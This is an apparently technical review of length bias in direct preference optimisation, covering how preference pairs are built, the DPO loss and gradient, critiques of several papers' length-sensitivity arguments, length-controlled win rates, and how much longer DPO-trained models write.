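# Length bias in direct preference optimisation and how preference pairs are built to control it

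## Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example, called a preference pair, holds one prompt and two responses, the better marked chosen and the worse marked rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. DPO skips the reward model. Open-source developers adopted DPO quickly, and *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that nine of the top ten models on a popular leaderboard of open models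 used it in training.

A preference pair records which response was preferred, but not why. If the preferred responses also tend to be longer, the model can learn to write at length instead of learning whatever made them better.

### Where the pairs come from

Preference pairs originally came from human labellers. A developer takes a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training to imitate good answers), samples two answers to a prompt, and asks labellers which they prefer. Two datasets that recur in work on length, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and the Reddit TL;DR summaries, come from human rankings of this sort.

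Language models can do the labelling too, and a model used this way is called a language-model judge. To build *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui and colleagues collected four responses per prompt from different models and had GPT-4 score them for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes a version reduced to pairs, in which the top-scoring response is the chosen response and a random one of the other three is the rejected response.

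Preference pairs can also be built without a labeller. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from Tülu 3, an open training recipe whose GPT-4o scores cost roughly $10,000, and discarded the scores. They took every chosen response from a model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected one from a model half that size from the same family, assuming that the bigger model usually answers better. The resulting model still matched Tülu 3 across eleven benchmarks. They concluded that preference training depends mostly on the difference between the two responses, so long as the chosen one is not much worse than what the model being trained already writes.

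*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses both approaches. Some of its pairs match a chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter model with a rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and others are ranked by a GPT judge. The Olmo team found that the chosen responses tended to be longer in both kinds of pair, because the judge tended to pick the longer answer and the larger model wrote more.

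### From reward to loss

To get a training signal out of comparisons, one needs an assumption about how they come about. DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a single hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

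Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller is equally likely to prefer either of two responses with equal scores. If one response scores a point higher, the labeller prefers it 73% of the time, and a three-point lead raises this to 95%. The score combines everything that influences the labeller, including correctness, tone and length. If labellers consistently prefer longer answers, that preference therefore becomes part of the reward rather than noise.

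RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that earns the most reward while staying close to where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, which is usually the model produced by SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. A small $\beta$ allows the new model to move far from the reference.

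This problem has an exact solution. The best model is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective equals $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and this distribution, plus a term that does not involve $\pi$, so it is largest when the two coincide and the divergence is zero. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, but nobody can compute it because it is a sum over every possible response.

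Rafailov and colleagues got round this by running the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a probability that the chosen response $y_w$ beats the rejected response $y_l$, written entirely in terms of quantities that a computer can evaluate. Maximising that probability over the dataset means minimising the DPO loss:

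$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(y)$ is the implicit reward of a response: $\beta$ times the log-ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is the margin. For a single pair, then, the loss is just $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$.

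### One pair, with numbers

In this example, $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response has 90 tokens and the rejected one has 60. A token is a word or piece of a word, and a response's log-probability is the sum over its tokens. The reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −80. The table shows this pair at the start of training and in three states the model might reach later. The last column is the pair's weight in the next update, which equals $\sigma(-\text{margin})$.

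| State of the model | Log-prob. chosen | Log-prob. rejected | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −120 | −80 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | −115 | −90 | +0.5 and −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Both down | −125 | −100 | −0.5 and −2.0 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Wrong order | −122 | −76 | −0.2 and +0.4 | −0.6 | 1.04 | 0.65 |

At the start of training, the rejected response is far more probable than the chosen one, but this does not affect the loss. The trained model and the reference model are still identical, so both implicit rewards are zero. The DPO loss depends on how much the probability of each response changes relative to the reference model. The gradient weights are largest for pairs that the implicit rewards still rank in the wrong order.

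The second and third states have the same loss because the loss depends only on the margin. In the third, however, the model has become less likely to produce the chosen response, which researchers call likelihood displacement. Any change to the model that widens the margin lowers the loss, whether it relates to the answer's content or to its extra 30 tokens.

### Bias in the data, exploitation by the model

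Length bias is a tendency of data, annotators or judges to favour longer responses regardless of quality. Length exploitation is a trained model's tendency to write longer responses without a matching gain in quality. The two can differ greatly in size. Park and colleagues found that chosen responses in the Helpful and Harmless data averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a gap of about 5%, yet the models they trained wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

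A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues may partly explain why a small length bias in preference pairs can have a large effect. They counted bold section headings, of which their starting model wrote 5.9 per response. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the number to 4.4. But DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings beat a response with two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. When both responses had three headings, the number barely changed (6.1). This suggests that DPO pushes the model towards whatever distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one, without stopping at the level found in the chosen response. All the three-against-two pairs favoured more headings, whereas in ordinary data the shorter response often wins, so the push towards length should be weaker and harder to predict.

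Researchers had found length bias in reward models before DPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied RLHF on three datasets where the longer answer was preferred in only 56% to 63% of pairs. The reward models still relied heavily on length. On WebGPT, a set of long answers to open questions, only 2% of the reward gained in training remained when outputs of similar length were compared. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting model beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. Length cannot be the whole explanation, since picking the longest of eight samples from the SFT model gave even longer answers but won only 48% of comparisons. Balancing the pairs by length removed the correlation between length and reward on two of the datasets but barely reduced it on the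 third (from 0.67 to 0.62), so balanced pairs may not be enough to stop models from exploiting length.

### When the longer response deserves to win

Length can matter to quality, because a proof needs every step and a fuller answer may cover the user's particular case. Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise, and the Olmo team reports that scores on the mathematics benchmarks AIME and MATH rise with response length.

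In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split the quality of a response into desirability, which includes qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, the amount of content, which usually grows with length. When they pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, the LLM judge preferred the original, so length without added content did not help. When they asked GPT-4 for detailed answers, the judge preferred those to its standard answers. Human raters also preferred the detailed answers to the standard ones 62% of the time, but preferred concise answers to the standard ones only 11% of the time.

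Judges differ in how well they tell content from filler. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared several on two kinds of pair. When the shorter response was a truncated version of the longer one, all the judges picked the complete response, with accuracies between 0.88 and 1.00. When the longer response merely expanded on the shorter one, three judges, including Llama, still favoured it, GPT-4o was about neutral, and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter response.

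Length is a confound in preference data. A response may be longer because it is more complete or because it is padded, and only the first is a good reason to prefer it, but the preference label is the same in both cases. Removing every trace of length from the data would therefore also remove some of the completeness.

### Win rates and the length-controlled correction

The same confound also affects how developers evaluate the trained model. They usually report a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a fixed baseline's. AlpacaEval 2, probably the best-known benchmark in this literature, uses 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the evaluated model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

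Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length moves this number. They told the baseline model itself to be concise, and its win rate against its own standard answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. Told to give as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. Their remedy is to ask what the judge would have said had the two responses been equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

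$$q(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the general strength of the evaluated model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The middle term depends on the difference in length between their responses $z_m$ and $z_b$, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh flattens large differences, so adding words to a response that is already much longer than the other has little effect on the prediction. The last term accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all instructions with the middle term set to zero.

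After the correction, the concise and detailed versions of the baseline scored 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). Several open models trained on preferences fell on the leaderboard, which fits the suspicion that they had been benefiting from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

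The correction cannot separate length from quality where the two move together. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack that cut GPT-4's outputs to a few characters, except where an output was clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the bad results to shortness, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on the size of the length coefficient, now part of the method, brought it down to 12.2%. Other judge biases, such as favouring lists or their own outputs, remain in the score unless the regression includes a term for them.

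Hu and colleagues object to correcting win rates for length after the fact. Human raters gave GPT-4's concise answers a win rate of 10.8%, while the length-controlled win rate was 35.2%. For answers to a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic, the human win rate was 66.7% and the length-controlled one 49.4%. In both cases the raw win rate was closer to the human one. These gaps are weaker evidence against the correction than they appear, because the raters saw the responses at their real lengths, while the corrected score is meant to describe a comparison at equal length. Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each response with a reference answer from the same length band. With this method, the judge and the raters differed by about one percentage point. This is the cleaner test, although the main comparison covers only three styles of answer from a single model.

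Developers, including the Olmo team, still report the length-controlled win rate. This metric adjusts a model's score but does not make its answers shorter. On the March 2024 leaderboard, an older version of GPT-4 scored 30.2% and a Mistral model trained with DPO scored 30.0%, though the Mistral model's answers were more than twice as long.

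## How response length enters the DPO training signal

The DPO loss has no explicit term for length. Length enters through the probability of a response. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which makes the implicit reward a sum as well:

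$$\hat r_\theta(y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} d_t, \qquad d_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $d_t$ is the log-ratio of a single token, which is positive if the token is more probable than under the reference model and negative if it is less probable. The implicit reward equals $\beta\,|y|\,\bar d(y)$, where $\bar d(y)$ is the average of these log-ratios, so length multiplies the average change per token. If training makes every token of a response 2% more probable and $\beta = 0.1$, a 100-token response has an implicit reward of about 0.2, and a 300-token response has about 0.6.

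The gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model's parameters, has the same structure. With $m$ for the margin, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t})\right]$$

In the DPO gradient, every token in a pair has the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the implicit reward margin, so a chosen response of 90 tokens contributes 90 terms and a rejected response of 60 tokens contributes 60. The longer response does not necessarily have the larger total, because the terms can point in different directions and partly cancel. But any effect that many tokens share, such as a slightly higher probability of continuing instead of stopping, adds up roughly in proportion to length.

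### The standard loss is not length-normalised

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, a comparison of five open preference datasets, call the DPO objective "inherently length-normalized". The formula above contradicts this. A length-normalised loss would divide each sum by the number of tokens in it:

$$\hat r_{\text{norm}}(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} d_t = \beta\,\bar d(y)$$

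With this version, the 100-token and 300-token responses in the example would have equal rewards, whereas with the standard version the longer one has three times the reward of the shorter.

The confusion may come from the reference model. Subtracting its log-probabilities gives long and short responses the same starting reward of zero, but as training changes the policy's log-probabilities, the reward still sums those changes over every token.

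Djuhera and colleagues themselves trained with a separate length-normalised version of the loss. For their claim they cite the Tülu 3 technical report, *Tulu 3* (2024), but it compares DPO and length-normalised DPO as two methods. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the same distinction, where the standard version uses a plain sum and the other divides by length. The appendix to *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, gives the reason for dividing: with the sum, part of the reward gap between responses of different lengths reflects length instead of quality.

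Both of these 2026 papers set $\beta$ to 5 when they average log-ratios over tokens, whereas 0.1 is a common choice when summing them. In a 50-token response, both settings multiply each token's log-ratio by 0.1, since 5/50 is 0.1. In a 500-token response, the normalised loss multiplies it by only 0.01.

### A worked example

To isolate the effect of length, suppose that training raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by the same small amount $\delta$. This is a simplification, since real training changes different tokens by different amounts and lowers many of them. Its advantage is that the content of the responses drops out. Let $G$ be the length gap, the number of tokens in the chosen response minus the number in the rejected one. The margin, which starts at zero, becomes

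$$m = \beta\,\delta\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big) = \beta\,\delta\,G$$

and the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta\delta G)$ has the slope

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\delta} = -\beta\,G\,\sigma(-\beta\delta G), \qquad \text{which is } -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta G \text{ at } \delta = 0.$$

A negative slope means that raising $\delta$ lowers the loss. In the Helpful and Harmless data, the chosen response is on average 3.9 tokens longer than the rejected one, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the average slope at the start of training is $-\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times 3.9 = -0.195$.

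The average slope is small compared with the slope of a single pair, which is −5 when the chosen response is 100 tokens longer and +5 when the rejected response is 100 tokens longer. Such pairs largely cancel out, but the remainder points in the same direction on average, so it can build up over thousands of updates.

### Liu and colleagues' proof of length sensitivity

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, set out to prove that DPO is sensitive to length. This is the theoretical part of LD-DPO, a modified loss that gives less weight to the extra tokens of the longer response. They treat the loss on one pair as a function of two numbers, the trained model's probability of the chosen response, $X_1$, and of the rejected response, $X_2$. The reference model's probabilities of the two responses, $K_1$ and $K_2$, are constants. The loss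 is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{(K_2 X_1)^\beta}{(K_2 X_1)^\beta + (K_1 X_2)^\beta}$$

and its two derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial X_1} = -\frac{\beta\,(K_1X_2)^\beta}{X_1\big[(K_2X_1)^\beta + (K_1X_2)^\beta\big]}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial X_2} = \frac{\beta\,(K_1X_2)^\beta}{X_2\big[(K_2X_1)^\beta + (K_1X_2)^\beta\big]}$$

Apart from their signs, the two differ only in the first factor of the denominator. Dividing one by the other therefore leaves

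$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial X_1}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial X_2}\right| = \frac{X_2}{X_1}$$

The loss is more sensitive to the probability of the less probable response. This is usually the longer response, because each additional token multiplies the probability by at most one.

Liu and colleagues expect training to act mainly on the longer response in a pair, because the derivative for that response is larger. On this account, pairs with a longer chosen response teach the model to write at length, because training mainly makes that response more likely. When the rejected response is longer, training mainly makes it less likely, but this does not reliably teach the model to be brief, because the probability can go to responses other than the short chosen one.

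The algebra is correct but less relevant to training than it seems, because training changes the model's parameters rather than changing the probabilities directly. In the example pair from the previous section, the chosen response starts with a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one with −80, so the ratio $X_2/X_1$ is $e^{40}$, more than $10^{17}$. No real update is that lopsided. A change in the parameters moves $X_1$ by an amount proportional to $X_1$, which cancels the $1/X_1$ in the derivative. The derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ and $+\beta\sigma(-m)$, which are equal in size whatever the lengths. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey of preference learning, states a similar inequality between the derivatives for log-probabilities, where it does not hold. When the gradient is taken with respect to the parameters,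 the difference that remains is in the number of token terms.

Liu and colleagues also argue in an appendix that longer data make the parameters update faster, because the derivatives grow as the probabilities shrink. Their argument holds the reference model's probabilities, $K_1$ and $K_2$, fixed. But a longer response also has a lower probability under the reference model, and the two effects cancel exactly at the start of training.

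They measured how much log-probability the longer response's extra tokens account for, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the UltraFeedback data. They compared the log-probabilities of the two responses, first in full and then only up to the length of the shorter one. Dropping the extra tokens raised the average difference (chosen minus rejected) by 18.4 where the chosen response was longer, and lowered it by 13.7 where the rejected one was longer. They did not subtract the reference model's log-probabilities, so the figures show that length strongly affects how likely a response is, but not that it strongly affects the implicit reward.

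Liu and colleagues attribute verbosity mainly to the pull towards longer chosen responses, but one of their experiments suggests that pairs in which the rejected response is longer matter about as much. Applying their correction only to chosen responses shortened the model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 by 41 tokens, and applying it only to rejected responses shortened them by 42.

### Lu and colleagues on unequal token counts

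In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) start from the sum over tokens instead. They call each response's log-ratio a sequence-level KL divergence. The term is loose, but their argument does not depend on it. A KL divergence is an average over possible responses and is never negative, while the log-ratio of one response can be positive or negative.

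When the two responses are equally long, the margin compares two sums with the same number of terms, which Lu and colleagues consider fair. If the chosen response is much longer, its extra terms can inflate the margin, so DPO overestimates the reward. If the chosen response is shorter, DPO can underestimate the reward even when that response is clearly better. Lu and colleagues conclude that DPO learns too much from long chosen responses that are merely plausible and too little from short ones that are sound.

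To test this, they trained the same 13-billion-parameter model separately on the full UltraFeedback dataset and on two subsets of 27,000 pairs, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. Before training, the model averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks of mathematics, instruction-following, physical common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness. The average rose to 52.0 after training on the full dataset and to 51.0 after training on the subset with longer chosen responses. After training on the subset with shorter chosen responses, it fell to 40.6, and the instruction-following score dropped from 37.2 to 6.0.

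The subsets may differ in more than length, since prompts where the shorter answer wins could be unusual in other ways. Lu and colleagues therefore trained on the same pairs with SamPO, their modified loss, which samples an equal number of tokens from each response. The average for the subset with shorter chosen responses recovered to 49.7. Since the data was the same, the collapse must depend heavily on the loss. One likely reason is that most tokens in this subset belong to rejected responses, so most terms in the standard gradient lower a token's probability. However, Lu and colleagues measured accuracy in these runs, not response length, so the results are better evidence for distorted rewards than for verbosity.

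The terms "overestimate" and "underestimate" also need a qualification. The margin splits exactly into two parts:

$$m = \beta\,\frac{|y_w| + |y_l|}{2}\,\big(\bar d_w - \bar d_l\big) \;+\; \beta\,G\,\frac{\bar d_w + \bar d_l}{2}$$

where $\bar d_w$ and $\bar d_l$ are the average token log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The first part compares the average token in one response with the average token in the other. The second part depends on the length gap, and it is the margin from the worked example with $\delta$ replaced by the average of $\bar d_w$ and $\bar d_l$. It is positive for a longer chosen response only if that average is positive.

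In the example pair, the chosen response has 90 tokens and the rejected one has 60, and the second part of the margin is negative. After training had raised the chosen response's log-probability by 5 and lowered the rejected one's by 10, the margin was 1.5, with 1.67 from the first part and −0.17 from the second. When both log-probabilities had fallen, the chosen response's by 5 and the rejected one's by 20, the margin was also 1.5, but the parts were 2.08 and −0.58. The reward of the longer chosen response was therefore underestimated in both cases. This can easily happen under likelihood displacement, because the average token log-ratio is then often negative.

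Lu and colleagues also say that overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient. By the formula, however, a larger margin reduces a pair's weight, $\sigma(-m)$, so overestimation on its own makes the pair count for less. The number of token terms does grow with length. And where the second part of the margin is negative, a pair with a longer chosen response has more weight than the first part alone would give it. In the state where both responses had become less likely, the weight is 0.18 instead of 0.11. Length can therefore strengthen the push towards a long chosen response even when DPO underestimates its reward.

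### What comes from the labels and what from the loss

Liu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both accept that chosen responses tend to be longer, but they argue that biased labels are not the whole explanation, because DPO works with the probabilities of whole responses and this adds a dependence on length. They agree that a longer chosen response has too much influence and a shorter one too little, but they disagree about why. Liu and colleagues argue that a long response matters more because its probability is small, while Lu and colleagues argue that it has more terms in the sum. The gradient with respect to the parameters supports Lu and colleagues' explanation better.

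Lu and colleagues consider this dependence on length specific to DPO, since a reward model in RLHF usually gives each response a single score instead of adding up scores for its tokens. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models can still favour longer responses, but the models learn this bias from the labels.

The worked example suggests that the labels and the way developers select pairs set the direction of the length bias, and the loss then scales it by the number of tokens. If the average length gap were zero, the initial slope would also be zero, and the sum over tokens would not push the model overall towards longer or shorter responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* similarly links verbosity to the DPO gradient when chosen responses are systematically longer. An average gap of zero does not guarantee that a dataset is safe from length bias, because long and short responses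 also differ in style and content, which the example leaves out.

### How a model can write longer than its training data

Imitation has a natural target for length. A model that learns to imitate answers averaging 80 tokens does best by writing answers that average 80 tokens. DPO has no such target, and a toy model shows why. Suppose that after each token a model ends its response with probability $q$, so its responses average $1/q$ tokens, and suppose that training can change only $q$. To write $T$ tokens, the model has to carry on $T-1$ times and stop once. These decisions contribute

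$$(T-1)\log(1-q) + \log q$$

to the response's log-probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the term $\log q$ penalises a model that stops too rarely, and the best $q$ is one divided by the average length of the data. In DPO, both responses in a pair stop exactly once, so $\log q$ cancels out of the margin. What remains is

$$m = \beta\,G\,\big[\log(1-q) - \log(1-q_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

where $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability of stopping. The bracket plays the role of $\delta$ in the worked example, and here it is the increase in the log-probability of carrying on. If the chosen response were always longer, the loss would keep falling as $q$ fell, all the way to a model that never stops.

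Pairs in which the shorter response is chosen counteract the pressure toward longer responses, but may not cancel it. In a made-up dataset, half the pairs have a chosen response of 132 tokens and a rejected one of 28, while the other half have a chosen response of 32 tokens and a rejected one of 128. The responses average 80 tokens and the average gap is 4, both close to the Helpful and Harmless figures. If the reference model also averages 80 tokens and $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the trained model averages about 218 tokens, well above the longest response in the data. With $\beta = 0.05$, the loss is lowest for a model that never stops generating. A real model can lower the loss in many other ways, such as learning about content, so these numbers are not a prediction, but they show that a small average gap can still lead to a large change in length.

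The toy model reaches 218 tokens by extrapolating. It learns an implicit reward of about 0.0008 per extra token from responses of 28 to 132 tokens, and applies the same rate to lengths outside that range. Standard DPO has no step that would correct this, because the loss evaluates the implicit reward only on the two responses in each pair, and training doesn't generate or score new ones. RLHF does both during training, but a reward model that favours length will score long responses highly.

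Likelihood displacement creates further opportunities for unexpected outputs. When both responses in a pair become less likely, the probability they lose goes to other responses, and the loss on that pair does not depend on which ones. These other responses may be longer than either response in the pair. Geng and colleagues' experiment with section headings produced an extreme case of such overshooting. Park and colleagues link length exploitation in DPO to responses outside the training distribution.

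## How much longer DPO-trained models write, and where the length gap comes from

Park and colleagues were the first to document length exploitation in models trained with DPO. They trained the open model Pythia 2.8B on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and, separately, on the Reddit TL;DR summaries. For each dataset they tried $\beta$ at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and otherwise mostly kept the default settings of the original DPO code. They sampled 256 answers to prompts from the evaluation set and compared their lengths with those of the responses in the preference data.

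The labellers of both datasets had slightly favoured longer responses. The table gives lengths in tokens.

| Dataset | Chosen, mean (median) | Rejected, mean (median) | Difference in means | Standard deviation of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 79.6 (57) | 75.7 (51) | 3.9 | about 74 |
| TL;DR | 37.9 (36) | 35.2 (34) | 2.7 | about 14 |

These gaps are small compared with the ordinary variation in length. In HH, the standard deviation is almost twenty times the gap, so the length distributions of the chosen and rejected responses would look nearly identical on a plot.

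The trained models nevertheless wrote answers about twice as long, on average, as the responses in the data. Many answers had lengths that were rare or absent in the training pairs. Models with a smaller $\beta$, which are freer to move away from the reference model, wrote longer answers. But distance from the reference model does not fully explain the length. Some models that Park and colleagues trained with a length penalty ended up further from the reference model than the standard runs with $\beta = 0.5$, yet wrote answers of about the same length.

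### Growth in the first tenth of an epoch

Park and colleagues also tracked an HH run with $\beta = 0.1$ over two epochs, or passes through the training data. Within the first tenth of an epoch, the model's answers became almost twice as long as those of the SFT model it started from. Its win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. After that, answer length and KL divergence from the reference model kept rising, but the win rate did not improve.

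Rafailov and colleagues had already noticed that DPO does best on HH after a few hundred training steps and then stops improving. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because the model quickly learns to write long answers, which GPT-4 rates highly, and never learns the more complex preferences in the data. A run with a length penalty supports this explanation, since it kept improving throughout the two epochs. The early peak is hard to interpret, though, because GPT-4 favours longer answers and the win rate was not corrected for length, so some of the apparent gain in quality may just be the judge's bias.

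The speed of the growth is consistent with the gradient analysis. Every response has to stop somewhere, whatever its topic, so every pair with a length gap affects when the model stops. Far fewer pairs provide evidence about what makes a good answer on a given topic, such as cooking. A weak preference for length can therefore add up before the model has learned much about quality on any particular subject.

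### The implicit reward on the model's own answers

To find out why the model's answers were longer than the responses in its training data, Park and colleagues fitted a linear regression of implicit reward on response length, once for the dataset responses and once for the trained model's own answers. Length had little or no relation to implicit reward in the dataset responses, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variance in implicit reward in the model's answers. That range covers several runs with $\beta = 0.1$, including some with a length penalty.

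They conclude that DPO shares a long-known weakness of RLHF, in which the language model can learn to produce kinds of text that the reward model scores too highly. DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward still determines which responses the trained model is more likely to produce. If the implicit reward is too high for long responses that the data do not cover, the model will tend to write them.

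A developer who monitors a training run by checking the implicit reward only on held-out preference pairs could find no length bias in a model whose answers have doubled in length. To notice the problem, the developer has to sample answers from the model and measure their length.

The regression is weaker evidence for a learned preference for length than it first appears, because some correlation of this kind would show up in almost any fine-tuned model. When the trained model picks the next token itself, the expected log-ratio of that token is a KL divergence:

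$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\big[d_t\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \ge 0$$

The implicit reward adds up these log-ratios, so on the model's own answers it rises, on average, as the answer gets longer. Suppose the expected log-ratio is 0.05 per token and $\beta$ is 0.1. A 100-token answer then has an implicit reward of about 0.5 and a 200-token answer about 1.0, even if training changed only the model's word choice. Responses from the dataset need not follow this pattern, because the trained model did not generate them.

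This may be why the correlation also appeared in the runs with a length penalty, where answers stayed much closer to the SFT model's length. A cleaner test would use long and short answers from a third model, to show whether the implicit reward also rises with length in text that the trained model did not write. The doubling in answer length was measured directly, so it holds whatever the explanation.

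Park and colleagues acknowledged that they tested only the DPO loss, on one model size and two fairly small datasets. They suspected that many open models of the time had the same problem. Their indirect evidence was that open models that matched proprietary ones on AlpacaEval fell behind when the comparison accounted for length.

### Results from later models

Papers from 2026 show that DPO can still make models more verbose, but can also make them more concise. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), DPO lengthened a Russian-language corporate model's answers by about half, from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) tested DPO on models that both interpret and generate images. Training on preferences about image understanding lengthened their answers by a small but statistically significant 2.2 words, to an average of 34.9.

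Even this small increase complicated the evaluation, because the benchmark scored answers by how much of the relevant content they mentioned. The trained model's longer answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.50). According to the paper, length accounts for part of the measured improvement, but more detailed answers were the goal of the training.

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that DPO instead shortened answers on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Starting from an SFT model, standard DPO cut the average answer from 1,254 tokens to 921, while the win rate against an older GPT-4 rose from 9.9% to 38.5%. Starting from an instruct model, which had already been through more post-training, DPO cut the average from 580 tokens to 533 and raised the win rate from 37.6% to 54.0%. Longer answers therefore cannot explain these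 gains. The SFT model was unusually wordy before DPO, so its result may be weak evidence about models that already write concisely, but the instruct model's answers also got shorter.

The clearest case of DPO making answers shorter comes from *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which used synthetic preference pairs to teach a model new facts. The chosen responses followed a short template and the rejected ones were long and free-form. After standard DPO, the model's answers averaged 15 words. Some of the long rejected responses were correct and gave reasons, so training the model to avoid them also taught it not to give reasons.

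Three other preference losses went further and reduced the model's answers to two words. One was SamPO, which Lu and colleagues designed to give both responses the same number of tokens. Equalising token counts evidently does not remove the difference in style between a terse template and a full explanation.

The paper's own variant of DPO had the opposite problem. Its answers averaged 200 words at the best checkpoint and 382 at the last one, and between 3% and 14% of them ran past 1,000 words. The paper connects this to the extrapolation that Park and colleagues described. But in 300 answers of more than 1,000 words inspected on one benchmark, 95% of the sentences repeated one or two others. This repetition is a different failure from padding answers to get a better score from a judge, although both raise the average length.

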